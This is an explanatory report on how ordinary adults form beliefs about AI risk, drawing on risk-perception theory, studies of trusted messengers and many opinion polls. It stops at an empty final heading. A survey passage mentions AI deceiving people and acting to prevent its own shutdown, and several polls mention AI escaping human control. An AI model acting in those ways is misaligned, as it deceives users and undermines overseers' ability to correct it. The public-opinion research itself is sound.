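# How non-specialist adults form beliefs about AI risk, and which messengers and channels they trust

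## How do people judge a risk they cannot check for themselves?

Most adults neither build nor study artificial intelligence (AI) for a living, but many have a view about whether it is dangerous. They base that view on a little experience of their own and a great deal of what other people tell them. Researchers have used surveys, interviews, focus groups and tests of messages to study how people form these views, mostly in the United States and Britain. The ideas behind this research come from earlier work on nuclear power, elections and propaganda, where people also had to judge claims they could not check.

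Suppose a bus driver has used a chatbot twice, once for a recipe and once for a letter to a landlord. On the evening news, the driver hears the head of an AI company warn that the technology could wipe out humanity. The next morning, a neighbour shrugs at the story and says people talked the same way about the year 2000. The chatbot's two decent answers are not evidence for either view. The driver cannot examine the company's systems and would not know what to look for, so the driver has to judge the claims by who is making them.

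AI risk is any harm that people expect from AI, ranging from a lost job to human extinction. Catastrophic risk, which the company head was talking about, is the part of AI risk that involves mass death, loss of human control or extinction. A messenger is a person or organisation whose claims someone accepts or rejects, such as the company head or the neighbour. A channel is the way a message arrives, such as television for the company head's message and conversation for the neighbour's. The driver might believe a scientist on local television but ignore the same scientist in a clip forwarded by a cousin.

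Relying on other people is sensible when a subject is this hard to follow. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, describe trust as a shortcut. People can reduce their uncertainty about a new technology by learning about it, or they can rely on someone who seems to know. In the survey they analysed, of 32,330 adults in 20 economies, trust in institutions was only weakly associated with opinion about AI, and all the influences they tested explained at most 19% of the variation in opinion. The interviews ended in March 2020, well before chatbots were in common use.

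### What makes a danger feel large

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people is equivalent to one certain death a year. Hardly anyone is indifferent between the two, although society should be by this measure, as Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) point out in *The Social Amplification of Risk*.

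Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) describes psychological studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on scales such as how new, controllable and deadly each one seemed. The ratings fell into two broad groups. One was dread, the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, fatal, catastrophic in scale and unfair in whom it hits. The other was unfamiliarity, the sense that a hazard is new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood even by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths more closely.

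Unfamiliarity matters most when something goes wrong. Kasperson and colleagues observe that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor alarms people far away because they take it as a sign of worse to come. By the same reasoning, people would see a fatal crash by a driverless car as evidence about driverless cars in general, but would see one by a lorry driver as an isolated accident.

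Different kinds of AI fall at different points on Slovic's scales. Extinction by a machine that nobody can control is about as dreadful and unfamiliar as a hazard can be, while a chatbot that suggests a recipe is neither. A person's answer to a poll about AI risk therefore depends a good deal on which AI they have in mind. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) adapted the rating method to AI. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat", and had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts each rate 15 of them. The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. In their overall judgments, the public gave risk half as much weight as benefit, and the experts gave it a third as much. Dread may therefore determine how people see the worst scenarios but not how they see AI as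 a whole.

### How a warning travels

When few people have experienced a danger, most learn about it from others, who alter the information as they pass it on. Kasperson and colleagues describe this process as a signal passing through a chain of stations, each of which strengthens some parts of it, weakens others and sends on a new version. The stations include the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, friends and the person who finally receives the signal.

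The chain can raise or lower concern. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 probably killed nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power well beyond the United States. Radon gas in houses and driving without a seat belt are well-documented dangers that drew little public interest when Kasperson and colleagues wrote. They call the first pattern amplification and the second attenuation. In the driver's case, the television report amplified concern and the neighbour attenuated it. Four features of the information help determine which occurs: how much of it there is, how far credible people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what images its wording brings to mind. A week of stories about one faked video of a politician, illustrated with a robot from a film, provides volume, drama and imagery before anyone has worked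 out how many voters saw the video.

The nuclear comparison is limited because in that dispute the public mostly worried and the experts mostly reassured them, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from scientists and company heads. Neri and Cozman, as summarised by Brauner and colleagues, argue that experts can amplify fear of an existential threat through their discussion alone, without any actual disaster. This fairly describes where the fear comes from, but it does not show that the fear is mistaken, since an unprecedented disaster has no past example. Kasperson and colleagues would not call the amplified fear a distortion either, because they reject the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one.

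Their framework is easier to apply after an event than before it. Any station can strengthen or weaken a signal, so an analyst can use the framework to describe almost any outcome. They called it "fledgling" and left open whether it would ever predict which risks people amplify. It is more useful for identifying who passes information about the danger to the driver.

During an American presidential election, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly interviewed the same voters in an Ohio town. Few changed their minds, but those who did credited other people as often as radio or newspapers. This led to the two-step flow hypothesis, which holds that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", ordinary people who follow a subject more closely than their friends do, and from them to people who pay less attention. In *Personal Influence*, Katz and Lazarsfeld (1955)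 asked women in Decatur, Illinois, how they made decisions about food, fashion, films and politics. They also took the names of the people these women had talked to, so that they could hear from both sides of the conversation. In *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), Elihu Katz reviewed the tests so far and concluded that they largely supported the hypothesis.

For AI, the opinion leader may be a relative who helps the family with their computers. The media can still shape people's views by influencing that relative, but a survey that covers only what people watch and read will miss the relative's influence on others.

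Katz (2022) later qualified the idea in *His Master's Voice*, concluding that two steps are probably too few and that influence tends to come from equals rather than superiors. People also switch between leading and following, and some belong to no network at all. A study he worked on of doctors and a new antibiotic suggests that different messengers play different roles: the drug company's representative brought the first news, colleagues then shared their opinions, and a journal article served as confirmation. The driver could likewise hear about the risk of extinction from a company head, talk it over with a neighbour and look for a scientist to settle the matter. Katz thought it was still unclear how well the two-step flow describes social media. Some researchers believe that trends now start with bloggers, celebrities or almost anyone, while others believe that they still start with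 headlines.

### Whose word counts

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on why someone like the driver would take one person's word over another's, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four short articles on controversies of the day and varied the name printed at the end of each. Some booklets attributed an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others attributed it to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper.

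The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. When the article carried a name that students generally trusted, a net 23% of opinions moved towards the article's position (moves towards it minus moves away). When it carried a name they distrusted, such as *Pravda*, the net figure was 6.6%. The students learned the same number of facts in both cases, so the gap came from disbelieving the distrusted sources rather than failing to understand them.

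Four weeks later the gap had closed, at about 12% for the trusted names and 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss reasoned that the students still remembered the arguments but had stopped connecting them with whoever made them. We can't safely assume the same would happen with AI. Hovland and Weiss doubted that the effect would appear when a speaker and a claim are so closely linked that thinking of one brings the other to mind. A company head who says that the company's own line of business might end the world comes close to that case. Their participants were also students reading booklets with a lecturer in the room. Because no booklet carried a neutral name, Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether trusted names had made the arguments more persuasive or distrusted names had made them less so.

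Oppenheimer and *Pravda* differed in two respects, which Hovland and his associates later separated. In a definition that Mualla (1986) quotes in *Message Variation and Source Credibility in Advertising*, they divided credibility into "expertness", or whether the speaker knows the truth, and "trustworthiness", or whether the speaker would tell it. The company head knows far more than the neighbour about what AI systems can do but has a product to sell and perhaps a rival to hold back, while the neighbour has no special knowledge and no reason to mislead anyone. Kasperson and colleagues drew a similar contrast between an independent scientist, whose message may well pass as credible, and a press release from the nuclear industry, which needs something else to make up for doubts about its impartiality.

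An outsider can look up some evidence of a stranger's competence, such as a degree or a job title. Honesty is harder to check, and people seem to judge it partly by whether the stranger cares about the same things they do. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000), in *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception*, surveyed students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. The answers fitted a model in which people trust those who seem to share the values that matter to them on the issue, and this trust makes a technology look less risky and more useful. On this view, a parent who worries about what chatbots do to children might trust a head teacher on AI over a computer scientist who talks mainly about economic growth. However, the evidence is one survey of students, taken at a single time, so it cannot show whether the perception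 of shared values comes before trust. People may also assume that those they already trust share their values.

### Three kinds of trust

When pollsters ask about trust and AI, they usually mean one of three things. Trust to tell the truth is the belief that a messenger speaks honestly about AI. Trust to use AI responsibly is the belief that a person or body will handle AI well in its own work. Trust to decide is the willingness to let a body decide how AI is developed and used.

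One person can give three different answers about whether to trust the same company. The driver might believe the company head's warning, because it would be an odd thing to invent about one's own industry, but still expect the company to cut corners and oppose giving it any say over the rules. The driver might also trust a hospital to use AI on X-rays without ever wondering whether the hospital is honest about AI in general. If 30% of people in one poll trust AI companies to tell the truth and 45% in another trust them to use AI responsibly, the difference doesn't show that trust rose, because respondents answered different questions.

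Looser wordings make comparison even harder. The survey that Rice and Wu analysed asked how much people trusted the government, the military, the news media, scientists and business leaders "to do what is right" for their economy. One respondent may take this as a question about honesty and another as one about competence. Siegrist and colleagues define social trust as a willingness to rely on those responsible for decisions and actions in managing a technology. Their finding about shared values therefore applies most directly to trust to decide and trust to use AI responsibly. It could plausibly extend to trust to tell the truth, but that goes beyond their definition.

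Many polls report net trust, the percentage who trust a messenger minus the percentage who distrust it. This figure is useful for ranking messengers, but it doesn't show how many people have no opinion. Suppose 50% trust scientists and 40% distrust them, while 15% trust a little-known campaign group and 5% distrust it. Both score plus 10, although only 10% of people have no opinion of scientists, compared with 80% for the campaign group.

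### What polls, panels, focus groups and dial tests can show

Poll results about AI depend heavily on how pollsters word the question, whom they ask and when, according to *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They add that what people think about something differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, they found that the vast majority asked about thoughts and judgements, so few could measure a feeling such as dread.

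A random-sample poll gives every adult in a population a known chance of selection. With 1,000 respondents and opinion split near the middle, chance alone will usually move the result by no more than about three percentage points either way. This is the best way to measure how common a view is, but the three-point margin doesn't include errors caused by slanted questions or by people who never answer.

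An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers who fill in online surveys, often for small rewards. Polling firms weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but they cannot weight for everything. Panel members may well be more comfortable with technology than the general population, which matters more in a poll about AI than in one on a subject unrelated to technology. Panels are more reliable for experiments. If a researcher randomly splits a panel in half and shows each half a different message, the difference between their answers shows how the messages' effects on those people differed, even if the panel is somewhat unrepresentative.

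In a focus group, a moderator leads a discussion among a few recruited people. Researchers can hear reasoning like the driver's, which drew on the year 2000, the recipe and the suspicion that somebody is selling something. They can learn which arguments people use and how they combine them, but not how many people hold them, and one confident talker can sway the rest of the group.

In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which phrases in a speech won them over and which lost them. The dial records the immediate reactions of people who have agreed to pay attention, but not whether they believe the claim a month later. Among the Yale students who read a trusted source, nearly half of the change in opinion had disappeared after four weeks.

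## Do people think of AI as already here or still to come?

People's answers about AI risk depend on whether they picture today's chatbots or something like the Terminator, which may never exist.

In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that came to mind, and then sorted the answers into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%. Robots and science fiction came next at 8%, followed by images and videos at 7% and generative AI or large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at 6%. Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, 3% search engines and 2% virtual assistants. Driverless cars and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were each named by less than 0.5%. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type.

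*What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than three times as many people thought of chatbots as of robots and science fiction. The films people named included *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Pew's wording probably slightly raised the number who mentioned chatbots, since asking for a "type" of AI invites people to name a product.

Chatbots have quickly become familiar. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of adults said they use one, up from 33% in August 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) describes a poll with the research group Epoch AI in which 50% said they had used an AI service in the past week. About half of Americans can therefore draw on some experience of their own, while the rest know chatbots mainly from hearing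 about them.

Robots were more prominent in an earlier British study. *Scary Robots* (2019), by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. We can't treat the drop from 25% to 8% as a trend, because the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions. But ChatGPT, the product that now comes to mind first, did not exist in 2019. In the British survey, 30% thought it likely that computers would become more powerful than people, and only about a fifth expected to feel the effects in their own lifetime.

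### AI that people use without noticing

People also often use AI without thinking of it as AI. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (Maese) reports a survey of nearly 4,000 US adults that Gallup ran in late 2024 with Telescope, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Asked whether they had used a product with AI in it during the past week, 36% said yes, 50% said no and 14% were unsure. Gallup then asked about six kinds of product: virtual assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shopping. Almost all respondents (99%) had used at least one that week, and 83% had used four or more. Half of those who had said no to the first question had used five or six.

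Gallup's figure that 64% of Americans don't realise they use AI combines people who said they didn't use it with people who were unsure. It also depends on Gallup's definition of AI as computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human intelligence. By that definition, checking whether it will rain can count as using AI, but a person could understand how a weather app works and still not call it AI.

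There is some evidence that people don't count certain products as AI. In Gallup's survey, 35% of those who said they had not used AI had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa that week. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed students in Budapest, several of whom mentioned Siri but thought it too basic to be real AI. Other people may not know that a product uses AI. Pew found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least 11% read them but say they don't use a chatbot.

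If people don't think of route planners and film recommendations as AI, years of using them without trouble won't reassure them about AI, and they will apply the term only to whatever seems new or strange. Gallup did find that people who said they had used AI in the past week were generally more positive about its effects on society, although not about its effect on false information. That could mean knowingly using AI reassures people, or that people who already like AI are more willing to say they use it.

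Some people also think that abilities AI already has are still to come. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked when AI would be able to do various things, if ever. Many respondents knew that it can already recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half said that it can already deceive people, and fewer said that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. The survey counted these answers as correct, and its sponsor has an interest in showing that the public underestimates AI. Still, a listener who thinks deception is years away will hear a warning about it as a prediction, even when the speaker is describing current systems.

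### What people take from science fiction

The Budapest interviews offer the closest look at the role robots play in how people think about AI. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, none studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Each student first said what AI brought to mind. The interviewers then asked them to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected to happen.

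Interviewees easily imagined bad futures, many of them drawn from films. About a third of the sample used films as shorthand, like the student who answered "Like the Matrix!" without elaborating. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had also mentioned it unprompted. People can pick up the plots through jokes, memes and conversation without watching the films. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced him, although he had never seen it.

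Students found good futures harder to imagine. They hoped for better healthcare or a robot to wash the dishes, but few could describe a society that differed much from their own. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and blame a shortage of hopeful stories. Part of the explanation may simply be that a future in which everyone is satisfied doesn't have much of a plot, as one student pointed out.

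People can describe a robot war without expecting one. Most of the students thought that science fiction films take a real problem and exaggerate it. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and only six thought it completely unrealistic. One student said that she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner* when the interview began, but on reflection didn't think things would turn out that way. Pew's question would have elicited only her first thoughts. Some of the 8% of Americans who named robots or science fiction may likewise be recalling a film rather than saying what they expect.

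Films can even weaken warnings about AI. A few students found the constant gloom so excessive that they became more hopeful about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss a real concern because it resembles a film plot. Audiences already know the idea of losing control of AI, so a scientist who warns about it has to persuade them that it is more than a story.

By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they relied less on films. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Each round included only 30 people, all young, urban and educated, so the interviews can't show how far the wider public has made the same shift. The shift does fit with chatbots overtaking robots as the first thing people associate with AI.

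### A useful tool now, a dangerous machine later

A bus driver can get a decent recipe from a chatbot and still consistently believe that AI could one day kill everyone, because the recipe shows only what today's chatbot can do. The driver's idea of future AI comes from other people, half-remembered films and a guess about where the technology is going.

Pew's figures fit this pattern. Among Americans who use chatbots, 61% say the tools help their productivity and 9% say they hurt it. But among all adults, 40% expect AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, and 16% expect a positive effect. This contrast is clearest among younger people. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), but adults under 30 are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with 48% expecting it to be negative, compared with 37% of people aged 50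 and over.

Those comparisons are between groups, so the satisfied users and the pessimists could be different people. In Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 adults, 61% agreed that the rise of AI made them anxious and 48% agreed that its possibilities excited them. The two figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% agreed with both, and the overlap could be much larger.

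A good experience with AI can also cause worry. Some of the Budapest students thought that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the films might not be so far-fetched. Others thought that using it showed how much the films exaggerate. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?*, a study of attitudes to deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings made with AI), included an American focus group participant who could probably spot a fake for now but worried that this wouldn't last.

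Ideas about what makes humans special may help people keep the two pictures of AI separate. Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), in *Reflection of its Creators*, interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Both groups kept returning to "humanness", the traits that people think distinguish humans from other intelligent things. Both also discussed ethics, mostly from the view that people make AI and decide how to use it. The two groups held similar views but expressed them slightly differently.

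Jensen and colleagues asked separately what AI is used for today and what it will be able to do in future, including how long that would take. Someone could describe a tool that lacks some human quality, such as judgement or a will of its own, when answering the first question, and a machine that has acquired that quality when answering the second. People could plausibly see AI as both already here and still to come in this way, although this explanation goes further than the reported findings. The sample also leaned towards educated people, as 20 of the 25 members of the public had at least a bachelor's degree, and none was 60 or older.

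A much rougher source covers people with less interest in technology. In 2026 an AI safety campaigner travelled from Chicago to California by bicycle and train, interviewing people in the street along the way. The campaigner's impression was that hardly anyone had a paid account with an AI company or had heard of the tools that now write software by themselves. One interview was with the city clerk of Danville, Iowa, a town of about 900. The campaigner presumed the clerk was about the most technically informed person there, and took the interview as a sign of how much anyone in small-town Iowa knows about AI.

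Many of these people knew little about the latest systems but thought that AI as capable as a human already existed or was close. Most were willing to accept that something far cleverer could arrive within 10 or 20 years, and found the idea frightening once they had. They also agreed that AI might kill everyone, without seeming very upset. The campaigner attributes this to people rarely thinking about life in ten years unless somebody asks.

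The campaigner chose whom to stop, led them towards the conclusion one step at a time and published no counts. Many people will also agree with a friendly stranger. The claim that hardly anyone thinks ahead is hard to reconcile with Bryson Gillette's survey, in which about half of adults said they had thought about AI's long-term effects fairly often, though they may have overstated this. The street interviews do suggest that a person can accept a frightening prediction within a few minutes of first considering it, which is weaker than having already believed it.

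### How far away people put the danger

Surveys that ask for dates give a firmer idea of what people expect. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults in 2024, and 1,026 took part. Respondents said whether AI would bring about each of six developments and, if so, when. The table groups the answers for five of the six.

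| What AI would bring about | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major rise in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Machines that do every job as well as people | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |

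Swedes who expected mass unemployment mostly expected it soon. Those who expected uncontrollable superintelligence mostly put it further off, though about half of them thought it would arrive within 15 years, when most of them could expect to still be alive.

More people expected machines to escape human control (34%) than expected machines to do every job as well as a person (28%). This is odd, because a machine clever enough to overpower humans should be able to do most of their jobs. Perhaps respondents could imagine a computer taking over but not a robot doing manual work. Or perhaps they thought of films when answering the first question and of their own workplace when answering the second. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat these answers as parts of a single, considered forecast.

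Bryson Gillette's American respondents were much less likely to say "never". Very few thought "superhuman AI", meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, would never arrive. They did expect it much later than AI that matches human experts. Most (67%) thought somebody would develop it, while 23% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it.

The wording may explain much of the gap between the countries. The Swedish question described machines beyond human control, while the American one described only very capable machines. The American respondents had also just read that companies including Meta and OpenAI intend to build superhuman AI, and that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They accepted only part of this, as few believed that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

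The Budapest students placed their worst futures much further away, typically 100 to 200 years. The interviewers had asked them to imagine the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged them to think far ahead, but many went beyond that range. Their good futures, which included smart homes and household robots, stayed close to the present.

### Does distance make people worry less?

Vicsek and Pinter argue that putting a robot uprising two centuries away let students accept that the films contained some truth without having to do anything about it. They cite psychological research in which distant threats motivate people less than near ones. But an interview can't establish whether the remote date or the lack of fear came first. A student who isn't frightened by the idea might pick a remote date because it sounds about right for something so outlandish.

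Changes over time fit the theory but don't prove it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a repeated survey of American adults, found that people saw AI as more of a threat in 2023 than in 2021 and also expected sentient AI, meaning AI with feelings, to arrive sooner. ChatGPT came out between those dates and could have caused both changes without either causing the other.

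The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested more directly whether people worry less about AI when it seems further off, in a study that UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, each with a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. The nearer dates generally made people no more worried about losing jobs and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found that reading a forecast raised concern about unemployment somewhat but did not change views on policy.

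UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount. Menon and Zhang suggest that readers may have found that date more believable. They ran the experiment in March 2024, so a forecast for 2026 put the upheaval less than three years away, and many readers could have taken that for hype. A nearer date makes a danger more pressing but can make the person announcing it less credible, and the two effects may cancel out.

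The forecasts barely changed people's own estimates of when jobs would disappear. Someone who reads a forecast of 2026 and still expects 2045 hasn't come to see the danger as near, so the experiment can't show how worried that person would be if they had. It is good evidence that announcing an early date has little effect, but much weaker evidence that believing in one has little effect. It also concerned unemployment rather than catastrophe.

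The best evidence on catastrophe comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Its three experiments involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. In the largest experiment, people rated existential risks as clearly less likely than immediate ones such as bias and misinformation, but rated the impact as about the same if either were to happen.

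The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people seemed to rate the impact of those harms lower after reading about extinction, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. People seem able to take a remote danger more seriously without taking present ones less seriously, as one would expect if they think of AI as both already here and still to come.

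Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. A person who expects disaster in 2050 and a person who expects no disaster could both give a low rating, but they would need different kinds of persuasion. In the Swedish survey, two-thirds said that uncontrollable superintelligence would never happen, and only 11% put it more than 20 years away. Most of those respondents would have to be convinced that it could happen before an earlier date would matter to them.

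## Which AI risks worry people, and where does catastrophe rank?

Americans are most likely to worry that AI will take jobs, weaken people's ability to think and spread falsehoods. Catastrophe ranks lower in polls that include it in their list of risks. But the share of people who see a danger of catastrophe ranges from 20% to 73% across polls, and much of that variation comes from how the pollsters asked.

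### The fears at the top of the list

The most detailed ranking comes from the Anthropic Public Record, a survey series run by the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It drew 52 samples from its online panel, one for each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and weighted the answers to match the population. Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, marked each one that concerned them personally and rated their worry on a five-point scale.

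Job loss worried 64% of respondents, "cognitive dependency" (people losing the ability to think for themselves) worried 56%, and misinformation worried 52%. Anthropic counted anyone who chose a point above the bottom of the scale, so these figures include people who were only somewhat worried. No other harm worried a majority, but each of the 20 worried at least a quarter of respondents, so the share who worried about AI "going rogue" must lie between a quarter and a half. More people worried about others using AI for crime, surveillance or terrorism.

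People also fear misuse more than rogue machines when they have to choose. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Slovic's work on dread would suggest that people fear rogue machines more, but Anthropic's percentages measure how many people worry about a harm, not how much it frightens them. Anthropic also points out that the leading fears all have precedents: automation put people out of work, smartphones made them dependent and social media spread misinformation. Non-specialists can imagine those harms from experience, but they have to rely on other people's word that an AI might go rogue.

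Job loss worried Democrats (67%) and Republicans (62%) at similar rates, and was the top concern in every state. Much of this worry is about other people's jobs, however. In an earlier Quinnipiac University poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed adults were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete.

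The fear of losing the ability to think is also mostly about the future. Anthropic asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't, so the people who rely on AI most are apparently not the ones who fear depending on it. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* similarly reports that more adults expected harm than good for each of 12 human capacities, including social and emotional intelligence.

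Anthropic has an interest in these results. It sells AI, it chose the 20 harms, and its announcement presents the findings and then its own policy proposals, including mandatory safety testing and plans for job displacement. Public fear of unemployment and support for regulation help make the case for those proposals. But the company also published some unflattering results, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

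Other lists put different harms first. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports whether people expect AI to do good or harm in 13 areas of life over the next ten years. People most often expected harm to privacy (69%), followed by children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%). Medical research was the only area in which more people expected good than harm. The list did not include catastrophe. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* covers technology in general, and reports that 84% were concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% that a technology would end the human race. The most common everyday fear depends on the list, but catastrophe ranks well below it when it is included.

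### How the wording makes the number

YouGov's 41% is one of many estimates of how many people fear catastrophe. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, gives a much lower figure. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) gives another, from a poll of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, an American magazine. The table compares these figures with those from Quinnipiac's September poll and the survey that Bryson Gillette ran for the Future of Life Institute.

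| Poll | What respondents judged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Of US AI companies: "There is a real risk their products will cause the end of human civilization" | 20% agreed |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said it was likely |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Whether "potential extinction of humanity" is a good or bad reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% said it was a good reason |
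| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

Laughlin's 20% comes from a list of 16 criticisms of AI companies. Only 39% agreed with the most popular criticism, which was about misinformation, and 38% agreed that the companies' products threaten people's jobs, although 64% had worried about job loss in the Public Record. The format seems to have lowered every figure, perhaps because people picked out the criticisms that struck them most. The 20% is therefore more informative as a ranking. About half as many people agreed with the statement about the end of civilisation as with the one about jobs, and the civilisation statement tied for last place with the claim that AI threatens the broader economy.

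Quinnipiac's question measures concern, not how likely people think the danger is. The words "could potentially" also make it easy to say yes. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be very concerned, given what is at stake. Someone else might think it almost impossible but say "somewhat concerned" because the idea is so horrible. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, interprets the 73% as people who believe there is a risk. That is fair if even a tiny chance counts as a risk, but it doesn't mean 73% expect a disaster.

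Bryson Gillette asked whether each of several risks was a good reason not to build superhuman AI. The question about extinction took for granted that it was possible. Respondents had just read a description of the technology that mentioned enormous benefits and "extreme risks". About the same share called each risk a good reason, with 66% for extinction, 66% for loss of control, 65% for the replacement of human decision-making, and a low of 61% for a transformation of society and its values. If people had weighed these risks one by one, extinction should have stood out. For extinction, 23% called it a bad reason. Some of them probably didn't believe in it, and others may have been confused by the "not" in the question.

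Jain's question is the closest of the four to a forecast. Suppose the bus driver thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. The driver could answer "somewhat concerned" to Quinnipiac's interviewer, and so count towards the 73%, and could tell Bryson Gillette that extinction is a very good reason to hold back, and so count towards the 66%. But 5% isn't "likely", so the driver would not be among Jain's 27%. On Laughlin's list, the driver might agree with the statements about misinformation and jobs but skip the last one, and so not count towards the 20%.

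The wording also helps explain why Quinnipiac's figure is so much higher than YouGov's 41%. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about the weaker claim that AI *could potentially* threaten it. About 14% of YouGov's respondents gave no view, compared with 2% of Quinnipiac's. The timing differed too, as Quinnipiac published its poll after prominent warnings about rogue AI agents.

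News reports can exaggerate the answers further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported in September that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) draws on a poll published by Politico that appears to be the same one, though people can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

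How pollsters recruit people also matters, especially for extreme claims. Roser excludes opt-in panels from his comparison and gives an example of why. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless or joking answers could similarly inflate the number of people who say they expect extinction. Such answers can't account for Quinnipiac's 73%, though, because Quinnipiac telephones randomly generated numbers.

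### Is concern growing?

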